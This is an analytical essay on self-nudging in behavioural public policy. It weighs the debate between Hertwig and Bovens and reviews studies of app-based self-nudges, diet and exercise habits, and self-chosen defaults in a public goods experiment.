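Hertwig answers that governments need both kinds of policy. He begins with John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. Germany's Free Democrats reasoned similarly when they rejected a sugar tax, saying that the state has no business in people's kitchens. Hertwig points out that industry is already in those kitchens. Food scientists have studied how a crisp's sound and surface texture affect the eater, and he thinks such products do enough harm to justify regulation and taxes. But taxes can fail too, for instance if shoppers switch from sugary food to food high in salt and saturated fat. Regulation is often slow, so Herzog and Hertwig call boosts a "first line of response".

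In *The real cause of our complicity*, a commentary on Chater and Loewenstein, Hertwig (2023) agreed that behavioural scientists have helped corporations blame individuals, and attributed this partly to the field's preoccupation with human weakness. In *Where next for behavioral public policy?*, Chater and Loewenstein (2023) welcomed the criticism but remained "unconvinced" that boosts would have much impact. They compared boosts to targeted education, which two other commentators said almost never changes behaviour.

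A mixture of policies is a sensible goal, but recommending one does not answer the crowding-out argument. If lessons in self-nudging made voters less willing to accept a sugar tax, a government that planned both might end up with only the lessons. The carbon-tax experiments suggest that telling people frankly how little they can achieve on their own would partly guard against this. The benefits row of a fact box would be a good place to tell them.

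### If people may nudge themselves, may their government?

Bovens mainly criticises Hertwig, Michie and colleagues, who favour boosts over nudges in *Moving from nudging to boosting* (2025) because they see nudging as individualistic and too pessimistic about human abilities. But part of his critique concerns self-nudging. He accepts that a person who nudges herself increases her capacities, but she can also do so by letting her spouse plan healthier meals, or by choosing an employer whose meal plan encourages healthy eating. In these cases she authorises someone else to nudge her and remains autonomous. Since citizens authorise their government democratically, Bovens sees no reason why its nudges should not count as building the capacities of citizens jointly, provided they are transparent and easy to resist, which protects those who object.

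Hertwig and colleagues do not take up this argument in their reply. They say that boosting is one tool among several and that they do not oppose seatbelt laws or tobacco taxes, but this addresses laws, not nudges. A better answer might start from how people withdraw their permission. A woman can tell her husband tonight to stop hiding the biscuits, but a voter on the losing side cannot dismiss the official who rearranged the canteen. She can also have an arrangement that fits her own goals, while the official has to find one that suits thousands of people. Both differences matter less when the official's nudge is easier to refuse. Self-nudging is clearly better for autonomy than a cafeteria layout nobody mentions, but only slightly better than a well-publicised default that takes one click to change.

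Bovens also points out that people who redesign a home are often nudging someone else. In a trial that Hertwig co-authored, children ate more fruit and vegetables when family meals lasted about 50% longer. A parent who adopts this practice gains a skill that the children do not. The children, like someone whose flatmate moves the biscuits without telling them, are in much the same position as the pupils in the cafeteria.

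Another of Bovens's objections concerns boosts that improve people's understanding of risk. For every 200 women screened for breast cancer, one avoids dying of the disease and three have unnecessary treatment. Women who understand this may decline screening, and some of them may die as a result. Bovens suggests that health services might "boost a bit less to save a few more lives". Hertwig and colleagues reply that the graphic he discusses leaves out false alarms, and that neither a medical industry with vested interests nor a paternalistic official should make this trade-off for women whose preferences differ. On autonomy, their argument is stronger, because each woman bears both risks herself.

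Bovens's argument is stronger when he turns to poverty. He asks whether advice on family meals diverts attention from neighbourhoods without decent food shops and from parents too stretched to cook. Herzog and Hertwig concede much of this about boosts in general. They warn that others can shift blame onto individuals by misusing the call for competent citizens, as the fossil fuel lobby did when it promoted the personal carbon footprint. They also call it a "serious risk" that boosts will discriminate against less educated or more disadvantaged people, who may find them harder to learn and use.

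Moving biscuits takes less learning than understanding medical statistics, so self-nudging may be fairer than many boosts in this respect. But people also need to be free to rearrange their surroundings, and that freedom is limited for a tenant who shares a kitchen or an employee who has to answer messages all evening. A default would reach both without requiring any effort from them. Herzog and Hertwig reply that nudges have a fairness problem too, because opting out takes some ability and motivation, and less educated or poorer people may be more likely to stay with the official's choice. Defaults may therefore give the least protection to the freedom of the same people whom self-nudging is least likely to help.

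## Does self-nudging work when it is tested?

Reijula and Hertwig did not test the self-nudges they proposed, and they call the design of efficient ones "largely an open research question", so research on nudges is a starting point. In the meta-analysis they consulted, moving food around had the largest effect of any kind of nudge on fruit and vegetable choices, at 0.39 standard deviations. But that estimate comes from people who did not know that anyone had moved the food. A woman who hides her own biscuits knows where they are and why she put them there, so the estimate applies to her only if a nudge still works on someone who understands it.

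### Does a nudge still work on someone who knows about it?

Reijula and Hertwig cite evidence on both sides. Holden, Zlatevska and Dubelaar (2016) pooled experiments on plate size and concluded that whether smaller plates reduce consumption depends on "who's serving and who's looking". Plate size had less effect on people who knew they were in a study of eating. Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that sets out which medical treatments someone wants if she becomes too ill to say. The form contained a default, which still influenced people's choices even though the researchers told them about it and let them revise their answers.

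These results are compatible, because people who know that a researcher is watching them eat may eat less from any plate, whether or not they understand what the plate is for. The advance directives are a better test, because participants knew about the nudge itself. But someone else had picked the default for them, whereas a self-nudger chooses the nudge and wants it to work.

*Self-Nudging for Accuracy to Reduce Misinformation Sharing Online* describes an experiment with 965 people that added this element of choice. The researchers explained an "accuracy nudge", a question that draws attention to whether a news item is true, and let participants decide whether to see it. The self-nudgers' preference for sharing accurate over inaccurate news was 1.66 times as strong as the control group's, and 1.32 times as strong as that of people who got the nudge without choosing it. The nudge evidently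 still worked when people knew about it. Choosing it may even have made it more effective, although people who choose it probably care more about accuracy to begin with.

Horneber, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *Conscious Consumerism*, got a weaker result when they had 1,096 people shop for a white T-shirt in a mock online shop. Every shirt had a sustainability rating of one to five green leaves. The researchers asked some shoppers, before they entered the shop, whether they wanted the shirts sorted by that rating. This self-nudge had only a weak effect on how sustainable a shirt they bought. Giving other shoppers a sorting option inside the shop had no effect.

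Horneber and colleagues cite earlier research in which self-nudges had less effect than preset nudges because many people opted out. Suppose a preset ranking would lead 20 in every 100 shoppers to buy a greener shirt. If half of the shoppers decline the ranking when given the choice, and the rest respond just as strongly, the self-nudge changes only 10 purchases. A government trying to cut emissions would consider that a worse result. But Reijula and Hertwig want to help people reach their own goals, and some of the shoppers who declined may not have had the goal of buying greener clothes.

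### A pause before opening an app

Self-nudges on phones are easier to study than those in kitchens, because an app can record what its users do. People install the app one sec to interrupt themselves when they try to open apps they have chosen to use less. A pop-up shows a message inviting them to reflect, makes them wait briefly and gives them the option of closing the app they were opening. Frederik Riedel originally developed one sec for himself, according to nextpit.

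Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 users for six weeks. On average, users gave up 36% of their attempts to open a target app once the self-nudge app's pop-up appeared. By the sixth week, they were also making 37% fewer attempts than in the first. For every 100 attempts in the first week, there were therefore about 63 in the sixth, and if users went through with 64% of those, they opened the apps about 40 times. This is 60% below the original 100 attempts, close to the 57% reduction that Grüning and colleagues report. Users also said they spent less time in these apps and were more satisfied with what they consumed.

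The study had no control group. Grüning and colleagues compared users with their own first week, so they cannot tell how much use would have fallen anyway. People probably install such an app when their phone use is bothering them most, and some would have cut down without it. The participants were also self-selected, because one sec collects data only from users who opt in to its studies and fill out surveys at the start and the end. This leaves out anyone who deleted the app in annoyance after a week. Two of the three authors also have ties to the app, since Riedel developed it and Grüning is the company's lead scientist.

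These problems matter less for the 36% figure. When someone taps Instagram and then closes it after seeing the pop-up, the pop-up is very likely the reason, so the figure is fairly convincing even without a control group, though some users may have come back a few minutes later. The 37% drop in attempts is much harder to attribute to the app.

Grüning and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 500 people to test which part of the pop-up matters, using real viral video clips from social media. The option to dismiss a clip reduced viewing most. The delay also helped, but the message inviting people to reflect was not effective. The pop-up therefore seems to work by making it easy to stop, with reflection contributing little. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes self-nudges encourage reflection in the moment, but it fits Reijula and Hertwig's suggestion that a self-nudge can work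 when motivation is low.

### A randomised trial with mixed results

A trial of another app, Wellspent, did have a control group. In *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues (2026) recruited 70 iPhone users with an average age of 26, more than half of them students. Participants picked the social media apps they found problematic, usually Instagram, and set a daily limit for those apps. They also chose how long they could scroll before a reminder appeared, the reminder's tone and what they would rather be doing. When that time was up, a full-screen message showed how long they had spent in the app and suggested the alternative, such as a walk. They could dismiss the message and keep scrolling.

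Nobody received reminders for a week, and then the researchers switched them on for a randomly chosen half of the participants. A week later, these participants could keep or drop the reminders, and 23 of the 25 who answered the final questionnaire had kept them.

The reminders cut the time people spent on their most problematic app by about 29 minutes a day (95% confidence interval 16 to 43 minutes). People who got them also rated their smartphone use as less problematic. But the trial's primary outcome, a six-question score for problematic social media use, did not improve significantly. One of its questions was how often social media use had harmed the person's job or studies. People's confidence that they could regulate their use did not increase significantly either. A separate paper on the same trial, *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes*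 (Brockmeier, Mertens and colleagues, 2025), reported no significant effect on well-being, mood or stress across the whole group, but stress fell more among people whose phone use was more problematic at the start.

Only 52 people completed the final questionnaire, so the trial was large enough to detect medium-sized effects but could easily have missed small ones. Participants knew which group they were in and copied the screen-time figures from their phones themselves. One co-author worked for the company behind Wellspent, which also gave participants a free one-year subscription.

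The result on confidence matters because Reijula and Hertwig class self-nudges as boosts, which are supposed to build competence. They say self-nudging should strengthen self-efficacy, a person's confidence that she can control her behaviour and surroundings. If Wellspent's users spent half an hour less on Instagram each day but felt no more capable of managing it, the app may have worked much like an ordinary nudge.

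There are other explanations. Confidence is not the same as competence, and two weeks may be too short for either to grow. Mertens and colleagues also cite an earlier randomised trial of an app called MyTime, after which students did feel better able to regulate their use. Most importantly, Wellspent gave its users a tool without teaching them why it works, and Reijula and Hertwig consider that teaching essential. To test for competence, researchers would have to teach people the principle, take the app away and see whether they could then manage their e-mail or a new tablet on their own. Neither the Wellspent trial nor the one sec study did this. And because the Wellspent control group received no reminders, the trial can't show whether limits people set themselves work any better than limits set by someone else.

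### Do the effects last?

Few researchers have followed people long enough to find out whether self-nudging works. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Behavior Change Interventions for Digital Overuse*, reviewed 32 studies of digital tools meant to curb excessive use. Most of the interventions lasted four weeks or less, and only 12 studies followed up with participants after the intervention ended. More than half of the studies that described their target population concentrated on young adults. Only one targeted adolescents, and none dealt with short-video platforms such as TikTok.

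The limited evidence suggests that people return to their old habits. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* (2025) reports an experiment with features already built into iPhones, in which participants' old pattern of phone use began to return after a few days. One of the later studies that one sec lists, by Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024), followed more than a thousand of the app's users for about three months on average. Again, their attempts to open the target apps fell over time, but they also took periodic breaks from the pop-ups.

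Stricter measures might prevent this, but people may not put up with them. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a systematic review which found that strong lockouts work better than notifications, although users often complain that the lockouts are too rigid. It also cites research on people who abandon self-tracking tools when the tools don't adapt to changes in their lives. Reijula and Hertwig expect most of the effort of a self-nudge to come at the start. At least for phones, though, people probably also have to maintain the self-nudge, and they may be more tempted to remove it if it is stricter.

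### Food and exercise

There is less evidence about food, even though the proposal starts from it. The organic box customers whom Torma and colleagues interviewed are the closest real-world example of self-nudgers. Many had noticed that they did not shop as they intended, and they disliked how supermarkets steered them into impulse buys. Most believed that the box helped them eat more healthily and sustainably. They may well be right, but they had all chosen to subscribe, and we cannot tell from interviews what they would have eaten without the box. Reijula and Hertwig also cite field experiments by VanEpps, Downs and Loewenstein (2016) as evidence that ordering food in advance may lead to healthier choices, the idea behind the corporate dining room that Schelling had heard about.

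Older research on how people's surroundings affect their eating needs more caution. Reijula and Hertwig name Brian Wansink as a forerunner because he argued that people could control what they eat by rearranging their own kitchens. They add that critics' scrutiny of his empirical work led to many retractions and corrections. Using the term "self-nudging" loosely can also make the evidence look better than it is. *Digital nudging techniques for behaviour change in lifestyle medicine* (2026) counts keeping a food diary as self-nudging and calls the results encouraging. A diary may make someone more aware of her snacking, but it doesn't change her surroundings.

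In *Self‐nudging toward physical activity*, Bakker, Toyama and colleagues (2026) asked 1,540 Japanese employees how much they used ten self-nudges, such as keeping running shoes in sight or setting reminders. People who used them more were more active and reported better well-being. When 716 of them answered again three months later, those who had self-nudged more at the start tended to be fitter and more energetic, which in turn was linked to higher well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for starting levels. The adjustment makes it less likely that the results arose only because healthy people self-nudge more, but it can't rule this out, since people who already run are more likely to have running shoes to keep in sight. Ruling it out would take an experiment that assigned some people to self-nudge.

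### What happens when people set their own default?

Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2025), in *Trading off autonomy and efficiency in choice architectures*, compared defaults people set for themselves with defaults the researchers imposed. They used a public goods game, in which each player earns more by keeping her money but the group earns more if everyone shares. Their 1,080 participants, drawn from the general population in Germany, played online in fixed groups of four, one round a day for ten days.

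Every day, each player received 80 units and divided them between a private account and a group account. A unit in the private account was worth one unit to its owner. A unit in the group account paid 0.4 units to each of the four members, or 1.6 in total. A player's payoff for the day was therefore:

80 − her own contribution + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions)

Each unit she contributed cost her 0.6 units, whatever the others did, but brought the other three 1.2 units between them.

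| What the four players do | Payoff to each contributor | Payoff to each non-contributor |
|---|---|---|
| All contribute 80 | 0.4 × 320 = 128 | |
| Nobody contributes | | 80 |
| Three contribute 80 and one contributes nothing | 0.4 × 240 = 96 | 80 + 0.4 × 240 = 176 |

A lone free rider ends up with the most, but if all four players reason as she does, each gets 80 units instead of 128.

A player who did not log in on a given day contributed her default amount. In some groups the default was zero, which Diederich and colleagues call a selfish nudge. In others it was the full 80, a social nudge, meant to benefit the group and not necessarily the player. In the remaining groups, players chose their own default at the end of the first round. They could not change it afterwards, but they could override it on any day by logging in and choosing how much to contribute.

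Only 3 to 8% of self-nudgers chose each of the imposed defaults, zero and 80. In an earlier version of the paper, *Self-nudging is more ethical, but less efficient than social nudging* (2023), Diederich and colleagues reported that the most common choice was exactly half. Under the conditions they treated as standard, the average was 44%, or about 35 units. If all four players contributed that much, each would earn about 101.

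Groups of self-nudgers contributed consistently less than groups with the social nudge, which also contributed more than groups with the selfish nudge. Part of the gap between self-nudging and the social nudge came from missed days, each of which put 80 units into the group account under the social nudge but only about 35, on average, under self-nudging. In the standard version of the game, players with the social nudge missed about 15% of days. According to the 2023 paper, self-nudgers in that version also gave about 5 units less on days when they logged in, though this may have been chance, and they contributed no more in total than players whose default was zero.

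Diederich and colleagues conclude that a policy maker committed to letting people choose should make the defaults public. In the experiment, this meant telling each player the average default of the other three. A charity or energy supplier might publish what its members had chosen, though this would reduce their privacy if the group is small.

The experiment is useful evidence about policies that ask individuals to give something up for others, such as a default for green energy. Letting people set their own default respects what they want, which for most of them is to contribute something but not everything. But the experiment does not test self-control. A player who keeps her 80 units earns the most by doing so, and she is not giving in to an impulse she will regret. Her interests conflict with those of three strangers, whereas someone still scrolling at one in the morning is in conflict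 with herself. Tontrup and Sprigman (2019), whom Diederich and colleagues cite, came closer to studying that inner conflict. In their experiment, participants had control over their own choice architecture and used it to anticipate and avoid their biases, which left them better off.
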